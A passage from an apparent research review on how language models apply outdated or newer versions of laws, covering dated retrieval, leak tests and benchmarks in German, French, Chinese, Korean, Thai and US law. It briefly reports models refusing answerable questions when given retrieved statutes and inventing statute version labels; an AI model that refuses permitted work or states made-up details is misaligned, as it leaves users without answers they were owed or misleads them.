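Asking a model to check its first answer for later knowledge, and to try again if it found any, usually worked better. On events a week away, this cut the leak rate from 60.3% to 2.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 97.4% to 20.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But no method brought any model's leak rate below 38% on papers.

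The event questions may exaggerate the problem. One asks when a named cruise ship ran aground, which reveals that the accident happened. Declining was the only acceptable response, but a model trained to be helpful may have answered because the user seemed to want the date. The models are also old by December 2026 standards, and none of the four tasks involves choosing between versions of a rule.

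GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked later knowledge much more often when an event was a week away than when it was a year away. Disputes about which version of a rule applies often involve events close to a change, such as a hotel night in late June when the cap drops on 1 July. If the pattern holds for rules, an instruction to ignore later knowledge would be least reliable in those cases.

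## Whether looking up dated legal texts cures outdated knowledge

Dated retrieval can give a model the rule as it stood on a past date, so the model doesn't have to ignore what it knows about later law. If models apply the wrong law because they lack the right text, dated retrieval should remove most of their errors. Errors that remain with the right text in the input must have another cause, such as weak legal reasoning or a habit of applying the most familiar version.

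Tests on German, French, British and Chinese law suggest that retrieval works very well when the right text contains almost the whole answer, but helps less when the model also has to apply that text to a set of facts.

### An objection sent by email

A German tenant can object to a landlord's termination notice on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the objection to be in "written form", which means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, it has required only "text form", according to the German tenants' association (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025). Text form is a readable, lasting statement that names its sender, and the property owners' association Haus & Grund (2025) gives email and fax as examples.

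*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns this change into a test question. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025, can't find another home and emails an objection on 20 February. The landlord rejects it because it isn't a signed letter. The objection is valid, but a model with only the old rule would answer that the landlord is right, which is an outdated-law error.

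The full test has 312 questions on six German statutes, in three groups:

- 115 questions depend on a change that took effect after 1 November 2024, the date the researchers set as the training cutoff. The tenancy question is one of these.
- 113 questions depend on an older version of one provision. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, although police have been able to order such samples themselves since 24 August 2017.
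- 84 questions depend on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, so the company can't recover the other €200,000. Under the current cap of €1.5 million, it could recover the whole loss.

The last two groups test for newer-law errors, since the current provision gives the wrong answer.

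A model with a data cutoff of 1 November 2024 could have learned the new tenancy rule two months before it applied. The act that changed the rule dates from 23 October 2024, according to Deutscher Mietgerichtstag (2024), an association of tenancy law specialists. It appeared in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), on 29 October. A few days of coverage would probably have little effect on a model, but some of these questions may not depend purely on missing knowledge.

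### From the date to the answer

Prior and colleagues collected past and current versions of each provision, with the dates on which each version started and stopped applying. Their system then answered a question in five steps:

1. **Extract the date.** A simple pattern-matching program looks for the date in the question. The tenancy question contains two, but both fall in February 2025 and lead to the same version.
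2. **Filter the versions.** The system keeps only versions with *start* ≤ *d* ≤ *end*, where *d* is the extracted date. The version of section 574b that ended on 31 December 2024 drops out.
3. **Identify the statute.** The model decides which statute the question is about, in this case the Civil Code.
4. **Find the provisions.** The system selects the relevant sections from the versions that remain.
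5. **Answer.** The model receives the full text of those sections together with the question.

The researchers tried two methods for the fourth step. In the first, software converts the question and each passage of the statute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the six passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the similarity is

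(*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. In the second method, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses sections from it, as a lawyer might. On the questions about recent changes, the two methods did not differ significantly on any measure.

The date filter comes before the search because successive versions of a provision are often almost identical. The old and new versions of section 574b differ by a few words about form, so a search by meaning scores them about equally and could return either. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figure.

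In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap on 547 questions about 355 versions of five British statutes. Four models (GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3 32B) answered 21% to 26% correctly with an ordinary search by meaning, and 68% to 75% with a system that first identified the right version. Part of the gap comes from questions that ordinary search can hardly answer, such as which versions exist or when a change happened. A language model wrote the legal questions, and no legal practitioners reviewed them.

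A plain filter on version labels can work almost as well as a more complex system. VersionRAG stores documents in a graph that links each version to the next. In a test on software documentation with GPT-5.4 mini, the graph reached 86.1% accuracy and the plain filter 85.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding a prepared list of changes between versions raised accuracy to 94.4%, mainly by helping with questions about the changes themselves.

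### What the dated texts changed

Prior and colleagues compared the model unaided, with web search, and with each of the two forms of dated retrieval. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored each answer against a reference answer on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. The table shows how often the outcome received a perfect score, with a range where the two forms of dated retrieval differed.

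| Questions | Model | Unaided | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Change after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| One older provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| One older provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| One older provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
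| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

Dated retrieval had the best results in every row, and its advantage was largest for changes after the cutoff, where the unaided models were most likely to lack the text. This is consistent with missing texts causing most of the errors.

The reasoning scores are less encouraging. On changes after the cutoff, neither model gave any answers with fully correct reasoning when unaided. With dated retrieval, 46% to 51% of answers had fully correct reasoning. The rest had some flaw in their reasoning, including many that reached the right outcome.

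The version scores are odder because the filter should exclude every version that wasn't valid on the relevant date, yet only 70% to 75% of answers to these questions got a perfect score for applying the right version. For DeepSeek V3.2 on one older provision, the figure was 47% to 48%. The system may have picked the wrong date, statute or section, or the model may have relied on its memory instead of the text. Prior and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened, so we can't treat all the remaining errors as evidence against the idea that models mainly need the right text.

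Some of the failures were refusals. On one older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 refused to answer once unaided but 11 to 15 times out of 113 with dated retrieval. It may have treated the retrieved sections as insufficient. For a lawyer, a refusal is better than a confident answer based on the wrong sections, but the scoring doesn't count it as correct.

### How far to trust the German scores

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right outcome by luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of such questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

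*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

A score of 83% then corresponds to knowing about 67% of the answers, and 87% to knowing 74%. This adjustment is too large, because some questions ask for an amount or another specific answer. Still, the adjusted figures are close to the share of answers that applied the right version.

The unaided scores of 24% and 40% are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often applied the old rule. A model that always did so would get every yes-or-no question wrong, because reviewers rejected questions for which both versions of the rule led to the same result.

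The unaided models were also at a disadvantage because the instructions required them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. They received no texts, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times out of 115. Excluding those refusals, its 28 correct outcomes are 30% of the rest, still far below its 83% to 87% with dated retrieval.

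A more serious concern is that Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the questions and reference answers, and a related Gemini model judged the responses. If both models make the same error about German law, the judge could accept a wrong reference answer and mark down a correct response. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reduced this risk by reviewing all 697 questions and keeping only 312. None of the tested models was a Gemini model, so the judge wasn't grading responses from its own model family.

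A legal expert also scored 192 of the responses independently. Prior and colleagues measured the expert's agreement with the judge using kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for outcomes but 0.55 for whether a response relied on the right provisions. The table's outcome figures are therefore more trustworthy than the study's figures on legal basis.

These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but none of them easily explains a gap of more than 40 points on recent changes. The test is also easier than much legal work because the facts of each question include a date, and a date filter is only useful if it receives the right date.

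### Reading one figure from French tax law

A test on French tax law doesn't need an AI judge because each answer is a single number. France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and fell in steps to 25% by 2022. On a profit of €1.2 million, a company would owe €400,000 at the 2018 rate and €300,000 at the current one. Article 219 set the rate throughout, so a model that cites the right article may still have used the wrong version.

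For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of articles in French tax legislation, with start dates from 1938 to 2031. The latest dates belong to provisions that France has enacted but postponed. They then built FiscalQA Pro, a test in which a program checks whether an answer contains the right article number and figure for the date in the question.

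An early version of *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* reported results for 35 hard questions and four models. The fuller version from August 2026 has 209 scored questions and 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. Both versions compare the same settings:

| What the model received | 35 questions, 4 models | 209 questions, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
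| Only the question | About 7% | 3.0% |
| The current version | 11% | 2.7% |
| The right version of the right article | 87% | 99.1% |
| Versions chosen by a search system | 83% | 98.3% |

In the last setting, the system found up to five articles and gave the model the version of each that was valid on the date in the question. Every model in the larger test, including Gemma, scored at least 95% this way. Newer or larger models had little advantage once the right text was in the input.

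The low scores in the first two rows are weak evidence of how often a tax adviser would get a wrong answer, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model they tested had failed in four attempts without help. They also removed questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, with one exception among the 209. As the researchers acknowledge, models could hardly have scored well in those two settings.

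The scores near 99% are more informative, because the selection didn't guarantee them. They show that models can reliably find a figure in the right version of an article. But the questions give the date and usually the article number, and require no argument about the facts. This probably explains much of the difference from the German test, in which models had to decide whether an email met a formal requirement or how much a company could recover.

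The French test is also easier because Cymbler and colleagues chose obscure figures and left out well-known ones such as the corporate tax rate. A model that has only weakly learned the current figure should be less likely to use it in place of the supplied text. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a model answers when the supplied text contradicts a rule it has learned well.

The improvement from 87% to 99.1% with the right version came at least partly from a change in how the software selected text from each article. In the earlier test, it cut each article off after 6,000 characters, and in a few long articles the answer came after the cut, so an agent could have the right version of a rule and still lack the sentence it needed. The later test selected the most relevant passages, up to 8,000 characters per article, and the researchers checked that the answer was among them.

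The search system belongs to Talia, the Paris company where two of the three researchers work, and has not been released. Other people can recheck the published answers and run the 99.1% setting, which gives the model the right article, but they can't run the 98.3% setting.

### Why web search favors newer pages

A developer without a dated collection might give the model web search instead. In the German test, web search raised the share of correct outcomes for most models, but always by less than dated retrieval did. For ChatGPT-5.2, searching slightly lowered the share on both sets of questions about older law.

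Web search also did worse on older cases. Prior and colleagues split the questions about past law at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period they covered. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the newer questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged across all settings, scores on the newer questions were only about 0.04 to 0.06 higher, and the difference was statistically significant only with web search.

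The researchers attribute this to search systems that favor fresh content and so return the current version of a statute. The web may also contain fewer usable copies of a statute's 2006 version than of its 2020 version. The researchers didn't control which pages the search returned, so the study can't separate these explanations.

A language model that ranks search results may favor passages with more recent dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one. When the models ranked the dated passages, the average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries.

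This result is weaker than it looks. The passages in the top ten initially had the oldest dates, so replacing any of them would have brought in newer dates, even if the model had ignored the dates. The second ranking also started from a different order than the first, which alone could have caused some changes.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the order fixed and showed four open models pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They then put a 1980 date on the passage each model preferred and a 2025 date on the other, and asked again. Llama 3 8B switched to the passage dated 2025 in 25% of pairs, and Qwen2.5 72B did so in 9%. The researchers didn't report a test with the dates reversed, which would have shown how many switches came from adding any date at all. The models are old by December 2026 standards, and the queries weren't about law.

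Even a modest preference for new pages would matter for rules that change over time, because the newest page usually describes the current rule. Someone asking about the blood sample from March 2017 needs a page that describes the law as it stood before August of that year. Adding "2017" to the search could help, but the search would also match articles announcing the new rule.

### The archive behind the filter

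A system that looks up dated legal texts relies on an archive of past versions instead of the model's knowledge. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past statute versions, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions. Official services in France, Switzerland and other countries publish statute versions with their dates of validity.

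Where no such archive exists, someone has to rebuild past versions by applying each amendment in turn. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, tested whether language models could do this for four major German codes. The rebuilt texts were 93% to 99% similar to the correct ones, but they matched exactly in only 50.3% of cases with one amendment and 20.51% of cases with a chain of amendments.

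A missing comma may be harmless, but two versions of section 574b that differ only in the words for the required form are also more than 90% similar. If an archive had a wrong word there, it would give the model a text that looks precise and has the right dates but leads to the wrong answer. Similarity scores are therefore a poor measure of quality for this purpose.

Missing versions cause a different kind of error. Stuhlmann and colleagues removed some versions from their software archive and asked GPT-5.4 mini when particular features had changed. It named the right version 82.2% of the time with every version present, and 19.6% of the time with only 26% of them left. In the second case, 85% of its answers still gave the right interval between the versions that remained. An agent that treats the nearest available version as the valid one will sometimes apply the wrong rule without warning.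 If it knows about the gap, it can report such an interval instead.

### Putting the new law into the model

Before dated retrieval became common, researchers also tried to update the model itself. For *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had law students invent 180 amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, so that no model's original training data could have included them.

After the researchers retrained all of each model's parameters on the new texts, three of the four models could reproduce between 77% and 94% of the amended articles exactly, but they barely improved at applying them. On multiple-choice questions about invented cases, Baichuan2 13B rose from 42% to 44% and LegalAID 7B from 37% to 40%, while ChatGLM3 6B fell from 42% to 40%. The fourth model, ChatLaw 13B, gave no correct answers after retraining.

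Putting the right article in the input worked better, and the four models scored from 44% to 64%. These were small models even in 2024, and current ones reason much better. But as in the German and French tests, a text in the input was more useful than one the model had memorized, and neither guaranteed that the model would apply it correctly.

### Training an agent to search by date

Training can also teach a model how to look things up. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, did this with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Their agent, LegalSearch-R1, can search the web, read pages and look up articles in 16 Chinese statutes, each stored with the period when it was valid.

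The lookup first filters by date and then combines three rankings of the remaining articles: by exact keywords, by meaning and by shared words, with more weight on rare ones. An article with the ranks *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ gets the score

3 / (60 + *r*₁) + 2 / (60 + *r*₂) + 1 / (60 + *r*₃)

An article that ranks first for keywords, second for meaning and fifth for shared words gets a score of 0.097. One that ranks tenth for keywords but first for the other two gets 0.092, so the article with the better keyword match ranks higher overall. Favoring keyword matches helps with legal questions, which often name a specific article.

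During training, the agent made eight attempts at each of 3,584 questions. An attempt earned a reward *R* of 1 if the answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

*A* = (*R* − average of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each successful one gets about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The researchers also gave extra weight to words the model predicted with less certainty, because they expected these to include decisions about whether to put a date in a search. The number of searches with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training, even though nobody rewarded dates directly.

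The agent did best at reciting a named article as it stood in a given month or year, a task that mostly requires finding the right text. It scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the correct text, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working from memory. On the other six tasks in the main test, which include predicting charges and analyzing cases, the agent averaged 49.1, a good result for a small model but barely above DeepSeek-V3.2's 48.4.

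It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the dated lookup. Fan and colleagues trained a version without the lookup, which earned an average reward of 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the full agent. They did not report how the untrained model performs with the same lookup.

The filter is also looser than the German one. If a query gives only a year, the system keeps every version that was valid at any point in that year, and the model then has to choose between them. For the blood sample, "2017" would return both the rule that required a judge and the rule that replaced it in August. For the hotel claim, "2024" would return the caps of 150 and 120.

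One example is an inheritance case. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarized will in 2002 and an audio-recorded will in 2004, and both died in 2004. Under the Inheritance Law in force at the time, an audio recording could not override a notarized will. Under the Civil Code that took effect in 2021, the most recent will prevails.

The agent correctly chose the notarized will. Fan and colleagues credit the date filter with returning the old law instead of the new one, but their printed log shows that a search for "2004 notarized will" and "2004 audio-recorded will" returned both the old law and the 2021 provision. The agent had already learned from a web search that the rule changed in 2021, and it concluded that the older law governed because the events took place between 2001 and 2004.

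## Whether models pick the wrong law from ignorance or from habit

The agent in the inheritance case had retrieved both the old and new laws, and it chose correctly. When a model chooses wrongly, it may have learned too little about the old law to apply it, or it may have learned enough and still answer with the new law out of habit.

Ignorance and habit call for different remedies. Suppose the expense agent pays 120 for the night in March 2024, when the cap was 150. If it has seen only the July policy, the firm should give it the March policy. If it has both policies and still uses the newer one, the firm has to change how the agent chooses between them.

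A model may apply a new law to an old case because it never learned the old law, or because it learned both but defaults to the new one. Counting these errors can't show which cause is responsible. Better evidence comes from asking models directly about the old law, reminding them to check dates without giving them any legal text, and giving them both versions to see which one they use.

### Old and new law in 51,956 Chinese judgments

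Chinese courts still decide many disputes that began before the Civil Code took effect in January 2021. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half. All the judgments came after the Code took effect, so a model that went by the decision date would choose the Code every time.

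The researchers gave each model the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions should apply. The correct answer was whatever the court had cited. For each provision *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the version the court applied and *ŷ*ᵢ the version the model chose, with −1 for a provision that doesn't apply. The score for a case is

(number of provisions with *ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ ≠ −1) / (number of provisions with *y*ᵢ ≠ −1 or *ŷ*ᵢ ≠ −1)

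Suppose a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that names both but gives one in its Civil Code version has one match out of two, so it scores one half. If it also adds an irrelevant provision, it scores one third. If it gives both in their Civil Code versions, it scores zero, even though it found the right rules.

Running every model on every case would have been expensive, so the researchers drew 100 cases from each half and repeated this four times. In the main comparison, each of the nine models scored more than 0.70 when the Code governed and less than 0.25 when the old law did. The table shows four of these models, followed by two newer ones that the researchers tested separately.

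| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.743 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.717 | 0.323 |

The gap between old-law and new-law scores is smaller in the newer models, but all of them still have one. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium reasoning setting, had the best old-law score in the separate test, 0.410, but scored 0.682 on new-law cases.

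Huang and colleagues sorted the errors by type. If a case required three laws and a model missed two, the case counted as two thirds of an error. Applying the Code to a case under the old law accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, and the reverse mistake accounted for at most 14%. These shares partly restate the gap in the scores, since most of the errors came from old-law cases. They also show that the models seldom missed the relevant area of law altogether.

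An answer that cites both versions of a law counts as wrong, although a careful assistant might give a lawyer both when it's unclear which applies. The researchers also balanced the two halves of the test, so it doesn't show how often the mistake would occur in a court's ordinary caseload.

### What the models knew about both laws

To test for ignorance of the laws, the researchers asked fifty questions in which the models read a provision and chose which of two statutes it came from. For example, the Code lets the children of a brother or sister who has already died inherit in their parent's place, while the old Succession Law gave that right only to descendants of a child who had died. The models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

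Another 16 questions covered the transitional rules. One described a dispute over events from before the Code, with no exception, and asked whether the old or the new law applied. Every model scored above 80%, and several scored about 90% or more.

The result on transitional rules is less solid than it looks from the percentages, because a score above 80% can mean 13 correct answers out of 16. A model that knew ten of the answers and guessed between two options on the other six would get 13 on average. The questions also stated when the relevant events happened, so the models didn't have to find the decisive event in a set of facts.

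The questions about statutes have a different weakness. They test whether a model can recognize a provision when it sees the text, but the court cases required the models to produce it from memory. A model that can recognize a provision may still be unable to recall it, so high scores on these questions don't rule out ignorance.

### A reminder to check the dates

Huang and colleagues then repeated the old-law cases with a reminder in the system prompt. In the short version, they told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and "issues of retroactivity", but gave it no legal text and no rule for choosing between versions of the law. The longer version added a summary of the principle of non-retroactivity and its main exceptions.

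| Model | No reminder | Short reminder | Longer reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium reasoning | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.486 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
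| Qwen3 30B, not thinking | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

With the short reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from between 0.13 and 0.15 to about 0.5 across its three reasoning settings. This is the study's best evidence for habit. The reminder supplied none of the old law, so Gemini must have learned during training the old provisions that it now named correctly, and ignorance can't explain why it left them out before.

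Habit may not explain all of the errors, however, because even with the reminder Gemini scored far below the 0.84 it reached on new-law cases. It may not have known some of the old provisions, or it may have picked the wrong event to determine which law applied. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, and these results don't show whether it didn't know the old provisions or had a stronger habit.

A more serious problem is that the researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases. A model that always chose the old law when it saw the word "retroactivity" would score much higher in this experiment but get the new-law cases wrong. Mentioning retroactivity is also a clue, because the issue rarely arises unless an older law might apply.

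A similar trade-off appeared in the separate test of newer models, which used no reminder. When GPT-5.6 Luna went from no reasoning to its second-highest reasoning setting, its old-law score rose from 0.029 to 0.360, but its new-law score fell from 0.803 to 0.614. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model got better at telling the cases apart, but part of the change was a general shift toward older law.

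It seems more likely that the thinking models used the reminder to work through the dates than that its wording merely pushed them toward old law. Models that answered without thinking first received the same reminder and hardly improved, and Qwen3 30B got worse. If the wording alone had caused the switch to old law, these models should have switched too. Only a test on new-law cases could confirm that the thinking models worked through the dates.

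### More reasoning without a reminder

Without a reminder, reasoning longer often didn't help models on old-law cases, though it should have if the task were simply hard. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 across its reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 did improve, from 0.021 to 0.237. Qwen3 30B, a fairly small model, had the best old-law score in the main set, 0.292, when it answered immediately, but fell to 0.020 with reasoning turned on.

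The researchers also compared old-law scores with scores on three general reasoning tests, which covered science, expert-level academic questions and programming. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19 without a reminder and rose to between 0.47 and 0.70 with the short reminder.

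This pattern would make sense if models could reason about dates but rarely did so until prompted. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, because the comparison covers only 13 combinations of model and setting, or ten for programming, and several come from the same model family. With 13, a correlation below about 0.56 isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. With the short reminder, only the programming test's correlation is significant for its sample size.

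### What the entropy measure can show

Huang and colleagues suspected that models settle on the Code too early and that a reminder reopens the choice. To look for signs of this, they ran four open models on their own computers and examined the points in the written reasoning where a model named a law or mentioned something like retroactivity. At each point, a model assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every word or word fragment *v* that could come next. The researchers calculated the entropy of these probabilities,

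*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

and averaged it over all such points. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next word and rises as the probabilities spread out. If only two words were possible, a split of 90% to 10% would give 0.33 and an even split would give 0.69.

Both reminders raised entropy and scores in all four models. For Qwen3 30B in thinking mode, average entropy rose from 0.315 without a reminder to 0.462 with the longer one, roughly equivalent to moving from 90–10 to 83–17 in the two-word example. Its score on old-law cases rose from 0.020 to 0.450.

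The measure shows that the models were less certain of their next word when writing about versions of the law. It can't show that they were weighing the old law against the new one, since the uncertainty could be about phrasing. A reminder also changes what a model writes, so the researchers were comparing different passages rather than the same choice made twice. Higher uncertainty also doesn't always come with better answers. Between the short and the longer reminder, Qwen3 235B's entropy rose from 0.253 to 0.266, but its score didn't change.

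### Gaps in what models can recall

*LexKairos*, the test of eight models on Chinese law, provides evidence of ignorance. Li and colleagues asked 452 questions about which version of a statute was in force on a given date, and the best score was 60.62%, from Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode. The questions contained no case facts, and the only newer law a model could prefer was a later version of the same statute.

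On average, 85% of the errors named the right statute but left out the version label or got it wrong. For a date in 2010, for example, a correct answer has to specify the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law, not just the statute's name. GPT-5.4 left the label out in about 60% of these cases without thinking and in 30% with thinking, but the share of invented labels rose from 8% to 19%. Thinking seems to have led the model to attempt a label more often without giving it the missing fact.

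The models did much better when the question supplied the version and asked only whether it was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of these questions correctly in thinking mode, and GPT-5.4 answered 91%, while guessing would score about 50%. These models can often confirm a version that they can't name, and the same difference between recognition and recall makes the questions about the Civil Code hard to interpret.

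*LexKairos* and the Chinese judgments test different kinds of change. The Code replaced statutes that had different names, so a model can apply the old Contract Law without recalling any amendment's label. An amended statute keeps its name, so a model that can't recall the labels can't specify which version it means. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation for errors about amendments than for errors about the Code.

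*LexKairos* also gives reason to doubt that models choose the wrong law because they can't follow a sequence of events. GPT-5.4 put four events from a case in the right order 98% of the time.

Models also seem to have trouble with the text of older versions. In Fan and colleagues' recitation task, which covered 13 sets of amendments from 2000 to 2025, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on both older and later ones. Using the wrong version can reverse the outcome of a case. The researchers' example defendant gets one answer on probation under the 2009 version of a Criminal Law article and the opposite answer under the 2023 version. But the score measures only how much of the correct text a model reproduces, so a low score could mean that the model has barely memorized the old wording, or that it has memorized it but recites a more familiar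 version.

Other evidence on habit is inconsistent. Prior and colleagues call their evidence of a bias toward recent law "mixed", because their German questions showed a significant advantage for newer cases only when models searched the web. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier test, LawShift, that found the opposite error. When researchers changed the law, models kept reasoning from the outdated concepts in their training data.

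These results fit together better if models habitually prefer the most familiar law, whether it is the older or the newer one. A model trained on text from 2023 or later has seen a great deal about the Civil Code, so it applies the Code to old cases. When lawmakers amend a rule after most of the training text was written, the older rule is the familiar one, and the same habit would lead the model to apply outdated law. But none of these studies measured how often each version appeared in the training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

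### When the prompt already describes the change

When a prompt explains how the law changed, a model's wrong answer is less likely to come from ignorance. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests models on Korean law in this way. Each of 100 questions summarizes a real judgment and describes a change in the law. The model must then pick the combination of offense and trial dates that would lead to a similar result. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

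GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 60% of the time when the new rule governed and 5% of the time when the old rule did. Llama 3.3 70B scored 62% and 0%. Guessing at random would give about 25% on both kinds of question, so the scores of 5% and 0% suggest a systematic preference for the options under the new rule.

Another explanation, from Jung and colleagues, is that questions about the old rule are harder. If a court strikes down a criminal law after someone breaks it but before the trial, the model has to consider both dates and the effect of the ruling. Difficulty probably contributes to the gap, but difficulty alone should push scores toward 25%, not zero.

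Longer reasoning helped much more in the Korean test than in the main Chinese test. GPT-5's score on old-rule questions rose from 5% at the minimal reasoning setting to 43% at the low setting and about 50% at the higher ones. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 20% to 72%. The difference between the tests may be because the Korean prompts mentioned the change in the law, while the Chinese prompts did so only when they included a reminder. In both tests, longer reasoning helped most when the prompt mentioned the change.

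The Korean test is small, and only eight of its questions concern amended statutes. Most of the others concern laws that a court found unconstitutional or changes in precedent. The rules for how these affect past cases can differ from the rules for an ordinary amendment.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 open models the facts of past Thai cases and the sections of law the court had cited. Each model answered each case twice, once with the sections as they stood on the day of the decision and once with today's text. Three AI judges scored the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar exam's marking scheme.

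Giving the models today's text lowered their average score by 0.45 points in the 428 cases where an amendment had changed the rule, and made no difference in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed. If the models had answered purely from habit, the text wouldn't have affected their scores in either group. They used it at least in part, which supports supplying the right version.

However, across all the cases with amended sections, the right text raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the gain in score came from better reasoning in answers that already agreed with the court. Even with the right text, the best of the 13 models scored 5.75. The models also saw only one version at a time, so they never had to choose between versions.

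### 236 overruled precedents

Courts can also change the law by overruling their own decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and set three tasks: naming the overruled case, confirming a true statement that the later case overruled the earlier one, and rejecting a false statement that the earlier case overruled the later one.

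| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the true statement | Rejected the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The models could mostly tell that an earlier case can't overrule a later one, but they didn't always apply this when they had to find the answer in a long text. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled one from 1925. This resembles the result from the Chinese judgments, where models answered short questions about the rules correctly but then failed to apply them to a full case.

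Some of the high scores in the last column mean little, though. Qwen3 almost never confirmed a true statement, so it may have rejected the false ones because it tends not to answer "true". Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered "unknown" to the true statements (131 of 236), while GPT-5 wrongly rejected 55 of them.

Both models also did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named the overruled case for 82% of the later decisions from 1954 onward, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those from before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers.

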